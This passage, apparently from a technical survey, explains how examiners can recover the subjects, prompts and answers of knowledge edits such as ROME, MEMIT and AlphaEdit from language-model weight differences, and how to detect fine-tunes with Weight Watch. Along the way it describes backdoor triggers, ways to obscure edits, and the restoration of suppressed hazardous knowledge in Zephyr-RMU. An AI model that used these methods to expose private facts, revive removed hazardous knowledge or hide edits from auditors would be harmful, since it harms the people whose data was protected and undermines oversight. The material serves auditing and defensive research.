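Multiplying from the left by Kᵀ turns the first KᵀC⁻¹K on the right-hand side into G:

$$K^{\top}(C+KK^{\top})^{-1}=\left[I-G(I+G)^{-1}\right]K^{\top}C^{-1}.$$

The bracket simplifies. Since I is (I + G)(I + G)⁻¹, taking away G(I + G)⁻¹ leaves (I + G)⁻¹. Putting D back on the left and multiplying by C on the right gives

$$\Delta W\,C=D\,(I+G)^{-1}K^{\top}.$$

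The rows of Kᵀ are the edited keys, and the matrices in front of Kᵀ only determine how much of each key goes into each row of ΔW·C. Every row of ΔW·C is therefore a weighted sum of edited keys and lies in their span. If the keys are linearly independent and so are the residual vectors, the rows of ΔW·C span the same space as the keys.

The examiner gets this without knowing anything about D, and so without knowing the new answers. The examiner can also ignore MEMIT's weight λ, because it only scales C, which changes the lengths of the rows of ΔW·C but not their directions.

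An SVD of ΔW·C then produces N orthogonal directions that cover the span, where N is the count from the previous step. Sun and colleagues stack them as the columns of a matrix V_N. These directions may not be keys themselves, but the examiner can test whether a particular key lies in the span. Multiplying by C also amplifies the rounding noise, most of all in the directions that ordinary keys share, so it is safer to count the rank on ΔW itself and remove everything below the gap before multiplying.

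### A key for every candidate

To run that test, the examiner needs a list of names and a key for each. The examiner doesn't know what text the editor put before the name when computing its keys.

Sun and colleagues put every subject into the same sentence, "The mother tongue of … is". The sentence makes no sense for the Space Needle, but this does little harm. GPT-style models process text from left to right, so the vector at the last token of "Space Needle" depends only on the words up to that point. Of the words in the template, only "The mother tongue of" could disturb the key.

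The other words in a template seem to change the subject's vector very little. Sun and colleagues put the names of ten famous people, including Marie Curie and Alan Turing, into ten long sentence templates and ran the sentences through Llama 3. More than half of the model's attention went to the tokens of the name, and the vectors for each person were very similar across all ten templates. Ten names is a small sample, but a later test supports the finding. They repeated the attack on batches of 100 edits with four other templates, including one that begins with the subject's name and one that begins with "We know that". Across all five templates, three models and two datasets, the attack found between 93% and 99% of the edited subjects.

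When several layers have changed, the examiner works with the shallowest of them, because changes to deeper layers don't affect its keys. The representation of the name at a shallow layer also probably contains less information from the surrounding sentence.

Each candidate key k then gets the score

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert V_N^{\top}k\rVert}{\lVert k\rVert}.$$

A candidate's score is the length of its key's projection onto the span of the edited keys, divided by the length of the key. The score is 1 if the key lies inside the span and 0 if it is perpendicular to the span. KSTER ranks the candidates by score and returns the top N. For a ROME edit, the span is a single line, so the score is the absolute cosine similarity between the candidate's key and the recovered key.

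Sun and colleagues prove that this procedure returns exactly the edited subjects under certain conditions. The pool must include all of them, C must be invertible, and the keys must be linearly independent, as must the residual vectors. The proof also assumes that the generic sentence gives every edited subject a key closer in angle to the span than any other candidate's key. This assumption is close to the conclusion itself, so the proof mainly establishes that the examiner can recover the span exactly. Only experiments can show whether the keys of real names separate in this way.

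In a space of 16,384 dimensions, a random direction scores only about 0.08 against the span of 100 keys. Unrelated names will score higher than that because real keys have features in common. An unedited name gets a perfect score if its key happens to be a combination of edited keys, and near-perfect scores become more likely as the batch grows and the span covers more keys.

### The worked example completed

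The previous section's worked edit had the key (2, 1), a covariance matrix with diagonal (4, 1), and an update whose rows pointed along (1, 2). Multiplying by C gives

$$\Delta W\,C=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows now point along (2, 1), the true key. Suppose the pool also contains a rival subject with the key (1, 2). The cosine similarity between the two keys is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/5 = 0.8, so the scores are:

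| Direction the examiner compares with | True subject, key (2, 1) | Rival, key (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of ΔW·C | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Rows of ΔW | 0.8 | 1.0 |

An examiner who skipped the multiplication would accuse the rival, and with a perfect score.

In this example, a fairly rough estimate of C is enough to identify the right subject. If the examiner estimated its diagonal as (3, 1), the rows would point along (3, 2), and the true subject would still score higher, 0.99 to 0.87. The examiner would pick the right subject with any diagonal estimate whose first entry is more than twice the second, and the real ratio is four. The ranking also stays the same with the crudely rounded difference from earlier in this section, which has a leading direction of about (1.9, 1) when multiplied by C.

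### What changes for AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit uses a projection matrix P in place of C⁻¹, and the same Woodbury argument gives, for a first batch,

$$\Delta W=D\left(I+K^{\top}PK\right)^{-1}K^{\top}P.$$

The rows of ΔW already lie in the span of the projected keys, so there is nothing for C to undo. The examiner runs the SVD on ΔW directly and multiplies each candidate's key by P before scoring it:

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert V_N^{\top}Pk\rVert}{\lVert Pk\rVert}.$$

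Leaving out that multiplication would penalise the true subjects for parts of their keys that AlphaEdit had deleted.

Sun and colleagues prove that two sets of keys that are identical after projection produce the same ΔW. In the three-input example from the previous section, P kept only the last coordinate, so every candidate with a non-zero last coordinate would score 1.0 and the examiner could not tell them apart. A real matrix has thousands of inputs, and the experiments show that enough of each key remains after projection to distinguish the candidates.

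### How many subjects the attack finds

Sun and colleagues tested KSTER on GPT-J, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each test, they drew facts at random from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact or zsRE, edited them into the model in one batch, and gave the attack the subjects of all 2,000 records as candidates. They measured recall, the share of the edited subjects that appeared among the top N names, and averaged it over five runs. N is the number of edited subjects, so recall is also the share of returned names that are correct. A recall of 0.94 on a batch of 100 means that six of the 100 names are wrong.

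For batches of 10, 50 and 100 facts, recall ranged from 0.93 to 1.00. The lowest figure came from Qwen with batches of 50 CounterFact edits. These are the results for batches of 100, next to those of an examiner who sees only the two models' outputs:

| Model and dataset | MEMIT: weights | MEMIT: outputs only | AlphaEdit: weights | AlphaEdit: outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
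| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

The projection in AlphaEdit hides nothing from an examiner who has the weights, though it seems to help hide edits from one who has only the outputs, at least on Llama 3.

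The outputs-only method in this comparison puts each name into the same generic sentence, measures how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities are, and picks the names with the largest gaps. Asking several different questions about each name might well work better, so the table probably overstates the advantage of having the weights.

For single ROME edits, the attack found the subject every time, though each combination of model and dataset had only five edits. The outputs-only method missed only one subject, in a zsRE edit on Qwen. So for a single edit, access to the weights gives little advantage in identifying a subject that is already on the list.

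A pool of 2,000 names is small, and choosing 100 of them at random would find about 5% of the edited subjects. So Sun and colleagues enlarged the pool to as many as ten million names, using the film database IMDb, and again attacked batches of 100 MEMIT edits. On Llama 3, recall for CounterFact fell from 0.99 to 0.96, and no other combination of model and dataset lost more than two points. This is the paper's strongest result because it makes the attack practical against someone like Alice. An attacker who doesn't know whom a developer protected can try a very long list of people. However, film people may be easy to tell apart from CounterFact's cities and companies. A harder test would fill the pool with near neighbours of the edited subjects, especially names that end in the same token.

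The examiner needs only a rough estimate of C. Sun and colleagues normally estimate it from 100,000 Wikipedia samples. On Llama 3, the attack on MEMIT stopped improving at 100 samples, whether these came from Wikipedia or either of two other text collections, and the attack on AlphaEdit needed only ten. They also prove a limit on how much an error in C can reduce the angle separating edited from unedited subjects, so a small enough error leaves the ranking intact. In the two-by-two example, even a badly wrong estimate put the true subject first. An outsider who doesn't know what text the editor used can therefore estimate a usable C from almost any ordinary text.

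Developers may also edit a model repeatedly before they release it. Sun and colleagues applied between 2 and 10 successive batches of 100 facts and gave the attack only the total difference. Recall stayed between 0.94 and 1.00. The batches don't interfere with each other because the keys at the shallowest edited layer depend only on layers that no batch has changed. A subject therefore has the same key in the tenth batch as in the first. For MEMIT, each batch's ΔW·C has rows in the span of its own keys, so the sum has rows in the span of all the batches' keys. Recall for ten batches should be discounted somewhat, because those batches cover 1,000 subjects, half of the standard pool, and random guessing would find about 50% of them.

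### If the editor is unknown or the subject isn't in the pool

KSTER assumes that the examiner knows the editing algorithm. This is a mild assumption for the three locate-then-edit methods. ROME and MEMIT require the same calculation, so the examiner doesn't need to tell them apart. AlphaEdit requires a different one, but the examiner can run both and see which clearly separates the scores of a few candidates from the rest.

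The product ΔW·C can also help identify AlphaEdit updates. AlphaEdit writes only in directions where C is close to zero, so multiplying its update by C should remove most of it, and in the three-input example would leave exactly zero. A difference that almost vanishes when multiplied by C probably came from AlphaEdit.

The derivation above doesn't apply to MEND or to any other editor whose rows aren't keys transformed in a known way. The examiner can still list the changed matrices, but a low score for every name would be weak evidence that the subjects weren't in the pool. Sun and colleagues show that a developer can alter an edit to obscure its subjects, though this somewhat weakens the model's general abilities.

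The assumption that the true subject is in the pool matters more. KSTER always returns N names. If the edit concerned the Space Needle and the pool held only film actors, it would return the actor whose key came closest. If a batch of subjects was edited and the pool contains only some of them, the list will mix edited subjects with unedited ones, and the ranking alone won't show where one group ends and the other begins. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on ready-made pools, and suggest that attackers could narrow the candidates by following public trends or concentrating on a particular domain. An auditor who suspects political misinformation can easily assemble a list of politicians, parties and countries, but no such list would include an invented word used to trigger a backdoor.

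The scores can help distinguish an edited subject from a wrong candidate that happens to rank first. An edited subject's key should lie almost entirely inside the recovered span, while even the best of many wrong candidates will usually score lower. An examiner can add a few thousand invented names to the pool for comparison. If the leading candidate scores no higher than they do, its top rank is no evidence that anyone edited it.

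## Recovering the relation and both answers when both models are available

The rows of the weight difference depend only on the subject, so they can show that someone edited a fact about the Space Needle but not which fact. In the second stage of KSTER, the attack by Sun and colleagues, the examiner therefore queries both models. The examiner inserts the subject's name into many candidate prompts, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and looks for one where the edited model is much more certain of the next token than the original model. Someone who learned the subject another way could do this without the weights.

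### Ranking prompts by entropy

An editor computes its update to make the new answer very likely after one particular prompt. After a successful edit, the model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris" when it continues that prompt, while its answers to other questions about the tower should change less. Sun and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty by its entropy. If a model gives token t the probability p(t) of coming next, the entropy is

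$$H=-\sum_t p(t)\log p(t),$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when every token is equally likely. Write H for the original model's entropy after a prompt and H′ for the edited model's. The prompt's score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{H-H'}{H'+\varepsilon}.$$

The constant ε is one billionth and only prevents division by zero. Without it, the score equals H/H′ − 1, so the examiner effectively ranks prompts by how many times larger the entropy was before the edit than after it.

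Here is an example with invented probabilities and entropies in bits:

| Prompt: "The Space Needle …" | Original model | Edited model | H | H′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is located in the city of | Seattle 50%, Tacoma 25%, two others 12.5% each | Paris 97%, three others 1% each | 1.75 | 0.24 | 6.2 |
| was designed by | 16 names, equally likely | 4 names, equally likely | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
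| is a famous | landmark 98%, two others 1% each | the same | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The location prompt correctly ranks first. Ranking by the plain difference H − H′ would have put the designer prompt first, because its entropy dropped by 2 bits and the location prompt's by 1.5. Ranking by the edited model's entropy alone would have put "is a famous" first, although the edit didn't affect that prompt.

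The score ignores which token is most likely, so it can miss an edit. If the original model gave Seattle a probability of 98% and the edited model gave Paris 98%, the entropy could be the same in both, and the prompt would score zero. This matters to the privacy attacker, because a model that has memorised Alice's phone number may give it a very high probability. Comparing the two models' probabilities token by token would catch the change. Sun and colleagues do this in their outputs-only search for subjects, but they don't report trying it on prompts.

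### How often the true prompt ranks near the top

Sun and colleagues gave the attack 1,000 candidate prompts, most of them from the first 2,000 records of CounterFact and zsRE. The pool always contained the true prompt. These are the shares of edits for which the true prompt ranked first, in the top 5 and in the top 20, after batches of 100 MEMIT edits:

| Model and dataset | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
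|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Random guessing would put the true prompt in the top 20 only 2% of the time, so even the worst result here narrows the search a lot.

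Sun and colleagues attribute the lower figures on zsRE to the more complex syntax of the dataset's questions. A CounterFact prompt stops just before the answer, so the next token starts the answer. After a question, a model may begin with "The" or repeat part of the question, and its certainty about that first word has little to do with the fact. Recall also counts only exact matches to the prompt, so a differently worded question about the same relation counts as a miss.

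To account for near misses, they used a language model to compare the true prompt's meaning with those of the five highest-ranked prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity for the same batches was 0.86 to 0.88 on CounterFact and 0.78 to 0.83 on zsRE. Qwen scored 0.78 on zsRE, even though the true prompt was in the top five only 29% of the time. They give no figure for randomly chosen prompts, so it is hard to tell how good 0.78 is.

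Results for AlphaEdit were similar to those for MEMIT or somewhat worse. On Llama 3, the true CounterFact prompt was in the top 20 for 87% of AlphaEdit edits and 94% of MEMIT edits. For ROME on CounterFact, the true prompt was always in the top 20, but with only five edits per model.

The attack still works fairly well with a larger pool of prompts. Sun and colleagues added 9,000 prompts written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and state that top-20 recall fell by no more than two points, but their figures support this only for CounterFact. On zsRE, recall fell by three points for GPT-J, four for Llama 3 and eleven for Qwen.

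The original model mainly helps to rank the true prompt first. Ranking prompts by the edited model's entropy alone put the true CounterFact prompt first for 31 to 37% of edits, compared with 47 to 51% using both models. The share of edits with the true prompt in the top 20 differed by at most four points on either dataset. An examiner who knows the subject but doesn't have the original model can therefore still produce a useful shortlist of relations.

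### From the prompt to the two answers

With the right prompt, the original model gives the old answer, Seattle, and the edited model gives the new one, Paris.

Sun and colleagues report end-to-end results only for the old answer. These are the shares of old answers that the complete attack, starting from the weight difference, recovered from batches of 100 MEMIT edits:

| Model and dataset | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
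|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

An attacker who uses the top 20 prompts may get 20 different answers and still have to choose among them. The attacker could filter the prompts with little computation by discarding every one to which both models give the same answer, though the paper didn't test this.

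Errors in finding the subject and the prompt don't explain all the missing answers. For GPT-J on CounterFact, the attack found 95% of the subjects and had the true prompt in the top 20 for 99% of edits, but it recovered only 78% of the old answers. The original model probably sometimes fails to give the recorded answer even to the right prompt. The gap is much larger for Llama 3 on zsRE, at 76% for prompts and 42% for answers, and Sun and colleagues don't explain it.

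The pattern is reversed for Qwen on zsRE, where the true prompt ranked first for only 8% of edits but the top-ranked prompt led to the old answer for 25%. The attacker doesn't need the editor's exact words, since a different prompt such as "The Space Needle stands in" may also produce "Seattle".

The new answer should be easier to get with the exact prompt, because the editor optimised the model to give that answer to that prompt. Sun and colleagues tested ordinary MEMIT edits on Llama 3, again in batches of 100. The edited model gave exactly the new answer to 95% of CounterFact prompts and 91% of zsRE prompts, but only 52% and 80% when the prompts were paraphrased. An auditor with a slightly wrong prompt could therefore miss a planted answer, and should try several of the top prompts before concluding that the two models agree.

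The auditor should also avoid putting other text in front of the prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* that edited models can return to the old answer when the context mentions it. After AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer brought that answer back in 73% of their CounterFact test cases. They selected cases in which at least one edited model was already known to revert, so the rate for edits in general is probably lower.

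### Why the true prompt sometimes ranks low

On Llama 3 with CounterFact, most of the true prompts that missed the top five ranked either from 6 to 100 or from 700 to 1,000.

In the first group, prompts with a neighbouring meaning scored higher than the editor's prompt. Sun and colleagues give the example of the band Anaal Nathrakh. The editor's prompt, which used the words "was created in", ranked only 17th. Most of the top five were other prompts about places, including "The headquarters of Anaal Nathrakh is in" and "Anaal Nathrakh was developed in". The edit had made the model more certain of a location however the prompt was worded, even when the wording suited a company or a piece of software. This error may not matter much to the examiner, because the high-ranked prompts correctly show that the edit concerns a place, and some of them may draw out the right answers.

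In the second group, the edit made the model less certain. Suppose the original model gave Seattle 90% and one other city 10%, an entropy of 0.47 bits. A half-successful edit leaves Seattle and Paris at 50% each, an entropy of 1 bit. The score is (0.47 − 1)/1 = −0.53, which is lower than for a prompt the edit didn't affect. Sun and colleagues call these confused edits. They suggest that the required change conflicted with the statistics in the covariance matrix, so the editor raised the new answer's probability but not enough.

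That explanation fits MEMIT's formula, which balances making the demanded change against disturbing ordinary keys. ROME makes the demanded change exactly, so it should produce fewer confused edits, but five edits per model are too few to check this. The examiner can find confused edits by looking at the bottom of the ranking as well as the top, because a large rise in entropy is also unusual.

### Reading the new answer directly from the weight difference

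Everything so far depends on having the right relation in the pool. Reading "Paris" directly from ΔW would be simpler. The column of a ROME update is the residual vector d, which the edited layer adds to the model's internal state. The logit lens is a standard way to turn such a vector into words. It uses the unembedding matrix, which contains a vector for each token in the vocabulary. A language model takes the dot product of its final state with each of these vectors to determine the next token's probabilities. With the logit lens, researchers apply the same matrix to states from earlier layers to see which tokens they favour.

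An examiner who knows the subject can multiply ΔW by the subject's key to get d, compare d with every token's vector, and list the highest-scoring tokens. For a batch edit, the same multiplication gives the total change in that layer's output for the subject, which only approximates the subject's own residual vector.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often this list contains the new answer for ROME or MEMIT edits. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect the new answer to appear there. If the layers after the edit passed the added vector along unchanged, the best way to raise the score of "Paris" would be to add a vector in the direction of the stored vector for "Paris". They argue that ROME's update does this, but they don't measure how closely the two vectors align.

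The closest measurement concerns ordinary gradient updates. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) computed gradients in GPT-2 and Llama 2 models for 100 CounterFact prompts with new targets. They applied the logit lens to the output side of the gradients for the second MLP matrix. Training subtracts the gradient, so the target should appear at the bottom of the lens's token ranking. In GPT-2 XL it appeared there in most layers, most reliably for the vector from the prompt's last token. When they trained a small GPT-2 model to continue "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", most layers showed "Paris" or a related word, such as "Macron". The results were worse in the first few layers, where the logit lens is generally less reliable.

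This result may not carry over to ROME. A gradient at the prompt's last token is almost guaranteed to contain the target's stored vector, because the model predicts the answer there and later layers pass the signal directly back. ROME instead writes at the subject's last token, such as "le" in "Needle". Attention then has to move the information to the end of the prompt, and it can transform the vector in the process.

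For example, let d be (4, −2), as in the earlier worked edit, and suppose the stored vectors are (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "Paris". Reading d directly gives a score of 4 for Rome and −2 for Paris. But if a later attention layer swaps the two coordinates as it copies the vector, (−2, 4) arrives at the end of the prompt and the model answers "Paris". An examiner who read d directly would wrongly conclude that the edit's new answer was Rome, even though the edit had succeeded.

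*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compared each layer's contribution to the answer before and after editing, and found that attention in the middle and later layers provided most of the shift towards the new answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that different ROME and MEMIT edits rely on excessive attention in later layers. If d contains a component that attracts attention regardless of the new answer, the same irrelevant tokens could rank at the top of every list.

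ROME's search for d doesn't require d to resemble any token either. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) explains that the search rewards any vector that makes the complete model predict the new answer. Because d is the layer's new output minus its old output, it also contains old information about the tower with its sign reversed.

Two experiments suggest that the optimised vector isn't simply the answer's stored vector. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ran a rank-one edit with the target token's own output direction in place of the optimised vector. This put the target among the model's top ten predictions, while the optimised vector put it first but disrupted the model's general predictions more. When Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token in edited Llama 3 models, the new answer's probability rose gradually from layer to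 layer. A vector that pointed directly at "Paris" would more likely produce a jump at the edited layer. However, they read the whole internal state, so their result doesn't rule out a clearer signal in d alone.

Some editing methods derive their weight updates from vocabulary tokens. The method in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the direction of its update from the unembedding matrix and a single chosen token. When a developer uses it to suppress a memorised token, that token determines the direction, so an examiner could identify the token by calculating the direction for every token in the vocabulary and looking for a match in ΔW.

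For ROME, an examiner with the original model can test the direct reading on practice edits with known answers before relying on it. Meng and colleagues report that one edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on a single graphics card, so 1,000 practice edits would take a little over half an hour. The examiner could then count how often the right answer appears near the top of the list, and at which layers. If it rarely does, the edited matrix may still contain the answer in another form. Youssef and colleagues train the model's other weights to decode the new answer from the edited matrix, without assuming that the matrix points at a token.

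## Telling an edit from fine-tuning and reading fine-tuned differences

Sun and colleagues built KSTER for edits that follow a known formula. Most altered models were instead fine-tuned on new data, merged with another model, or quantized, which means storing the weights in fewer bits so that the model runs on a smaller machine. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B alone on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. KSTER would still return a list of names for any of them, so the examiner has to work out what kind of change was made and needs other ways to read a fine-tune.

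### Checking whether anything changed

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from all the bytes of a file. If a downloaded model has the same hash as the developer's release, nobody has edited the copy. If the hashes differ, the examiner learns only that the files differ, because changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and so does saving the same weights in another format or correcting a typo in the metadata. To learn what changed, the examiner has to compare the weights.

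A quantized copy never has the same hash as the original, but the examiner can quantize the original weights in the same way and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether this was possible for 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its floating-point settings. In a trial on four repositories, the published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. Once Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each matrix, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the examiner knows the exact build settings.

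A successful rebuild shows that the file came from a particular set of full-precision weights. If someone edited the model to place the Space Needle in Paris before quantizing it, a rebuild from the edited weights will still match bit for bit. So the examiner also has to trace those weights back to the developer's own release, as Liu and Tsai did for one repository.

### What each kind of change looks like

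When the weights do differ, the examiner can look at which matrices changed and at the singular values of each difference ΔW. These are the typical patterns:

| Change | Matrices altered | Rank of ΔW | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Second MLP matrix of one layer | 1 | One large value |
| MEMIT, AlphaEdit | The same matrix in several neighbouring layers | Number of edited subjects | A gap after the last subject, less clear in large batches |
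| LoRA fine-tuning | Often every linear layer, including attention | Whatever the trainer chose, such as 8 | A gap at the same place in every matrix |
| Full fine-tuning | Nearly all | Usually full | A gradual decline, often after a few large values |
| Merging | All those in which either parent differs from the original | At most the sum of the parents' ranks | A scaled mixture of the parents' values |
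| Quantization | Nearly all large matrices | Usually full | Many small values of similar size |

A low-rank weight change doesn't prove that a model was edited, because fine-tuning with LoRA also produces one. LoRA learns its change as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one, so the rank can't exceed the width of the narrow one. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained 4,760 fine-tunes with a LoRA rank of one. Each changed every linear layer, which makes them easy to tell from ROME edits, but a trainer can also apply LoRA to only a few matrices. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) used fine-tunes that altered a random subset of the matrices to train a network to identify the altered ones. LoRA factors don't prove ordinary fine-tuning either, since the editor in *LadderEdit* (2026)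 stores knowledge edits in that form.

The rows of ΔW offer a better test. After an edit, a few names should score almost 1 in KSTER, clearly above any invented names in the pool. Fine-tuning adds a gradient term for every token in the training data. Its rows therefore mix inputs from thousands of tokens, most of which don't end a name, so no candidate should stand out in the same way. This follows from the formulas, but an examiner should try it on practice edits and fine-tunes before relying on it.

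Merging can hide an edit without removing it. Suppose someone averages the weights of an edited model and a fine-tune of the same original. The merged model then differs from the original by half the edit plus half the fine-tuning change. The edit keeps its direction, but at half its size it may no longer be enough to make the model answer "Paris".

Quantization adds something closer to noise. Liu and Tsai explain that GGUF's 4-bit formats divide a matrix into small blocks and store each weight as a small integer times a scale shared by its block. In the GPT-J matrix from the earlier rounding example, a typical weight is about 0.02, so one step would be roughly 0.006 and the typical rounding error 0.0017. If the errors behaved like random noise, their largest singular value would be about 0.33, and a ROME edit of size 7 would be about 20 times larger. The edit typically changes a weight by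 only a seventh of a step, so most weights round to the value they would have had anyway, but the ones that don't still add up to the edit's direction. A single fact in a MEMIT batch changes each matrix less, so it could be much harder to find.

*Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) points out that rescaling a row of weights by a constant and rounding it to bf16 again leaves periodic gaps and peaks in the histogram of its values, as saving a JPEG image twice does. A ROME edit adds a different amount to each weight in a row, so it shouldn't produce this pattern.

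### Edits that someone later fine-tunes or compresses

A model may go through several of these changes in turn. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models and then fine-tuned them on data unrelated to the edits. These are the percentages of successful edits from batches of 100 zsRE facts, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning questions:

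| Editor and model | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

Full fine-tuning removed more edits than LoRA did on average, but its effect varied widely between models, and it hardly affected the edits in GPT-J. Edits made in larger batches were often lost more easily. With 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA reduced the success rate from 96.6% to 66.5%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits fade more easily because they lie in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so later training can overwrite them without increasing its loss.

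During fine-tuning, models also forget edited facts faster than facts they learned in pretraining. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned edited GPT-2 XL models on four kinds of data. Recall of unedited facts stayed at about 80% throughout, while recall of edited facts usually fell further.

The two papers disagree about how fine-tuning unedited layers affects an edit. Wen and Zhang edited an early layer, fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48, and found that the edits survived as well as ordinary knowledge. Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all of them. Later training may therefore leave in place a planted fact that an auditor is looking for, or remove a correction that a developer wanted to keep.

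Both papers judge survival by the model's answers. The trace in the weights may last longer, because the total difference is simply the edit plus whatever fine-tuning added. For example, take the earlier two-by-two edit with rows (1, 2) and (−0.5, −1), and let fine-tuning add a small change:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.1\\0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.9\\-0.4&-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

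The singular values are now about 2.42 and 0.08, and the leading row direction, multiplied by C, is about (2, 0.82). The true subject's key (2, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.997 to that vector, and the rival's key (1, 2) has only 0.75, so the examiner still picks the right subject.

An edit is easier to locate when the fine-tuning used LoRA. If the weight difference has rank 8 in every changed matrix except one, where it has rank 9, the extra rank probably comes from a ROME edit. Full fine-tuning doesn't fix the rank of the difference, so the edit stands out only if its singular value exceeds those that the fine-tuning produced in the same matrix. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often this happens.

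There is less evidence on quantization. *LadderEdit* applied 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B and rounded the stored factors from 16 to 8 bits, and the average editing score fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. The test rounded only the edits, so it doesn't show how well an edit survives when the rest of the model is quantized to 4 bits.

### Weight Watch

A fine-tune has no formula to invert and usually no single subject to find. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, Weight Watch, looks for the directions in which fine-tuning most strongly pushes the model's internal state. In each layer, it compares the original and fine-tuned versions of the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix, whose outputs are added to the internal state. It runs an SVD on each matrix's difference and keeps the top 20 left singular vectors, for a total of 40 directions per layer.

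The examiner then runs ordinary text through the fine-tuned model. For every direction, Weight Watch records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's internal state so far. It flags a text if any of its similarities fall outside these ranges, then widens the ranges to include them. The nth ordinary text has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 texts. The real rate may be lower, because one unusual text may set records in many directions at once.

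Zhong and Raghunathan first tested Weight Watch on models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, it flagged 93 to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They believe this was because the trigger included the common words "2024" and "OpenAI", which had already widened the normal range. A different set of trigger words gave a much better result.

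They also tested models that developers had trained to forget a topic, which is closer to what an edit for Alice's privacy would do. Weight Watch flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books. For Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36% of responses about the forgotten material. They restored 77% of Zephyr-RMU's original performance on a test of the biology material by removing the detected directions from its internal states. Suppressed knowledge can therefore still be in the weights, though the Harry Potter model was the most resistant to this recovery method.

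For an open-ended audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million transcripts through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.1 summarised the ten transcripts at each end of every direction. Qwen had 26 directions about emoji, while the other two models had one or two each. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

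The method can miss a topic even when the training data contained it. About 2 to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data was political, but none of its directions was political. The method also can't reveal a behaviour that never occurs in the text the examiner runs through the model.

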